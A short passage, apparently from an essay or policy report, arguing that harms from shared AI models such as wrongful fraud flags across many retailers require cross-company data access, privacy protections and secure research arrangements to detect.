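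A single company cannot detect some harms on its own. NIST warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and therefore make the same mistakes. If 1,000 retailers use one model, a customer it wrongly flags for fraud may be unable to get a refund from any of them, but each retailer would see only one refused claim. Outside researchers would need records from many retailers to find the pattern. Removing customers' names might not protect their privacy, because people can sometimes be identified from anonymised data. Researchers would probably have to work inside a secure system, under rules that prevent retailers from blocking unwelcome results.

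Assessing job losses and environmental harm also requires records, such as those showing how many call-centre workers the retailer has dismissed and how much electricity its agent uses.
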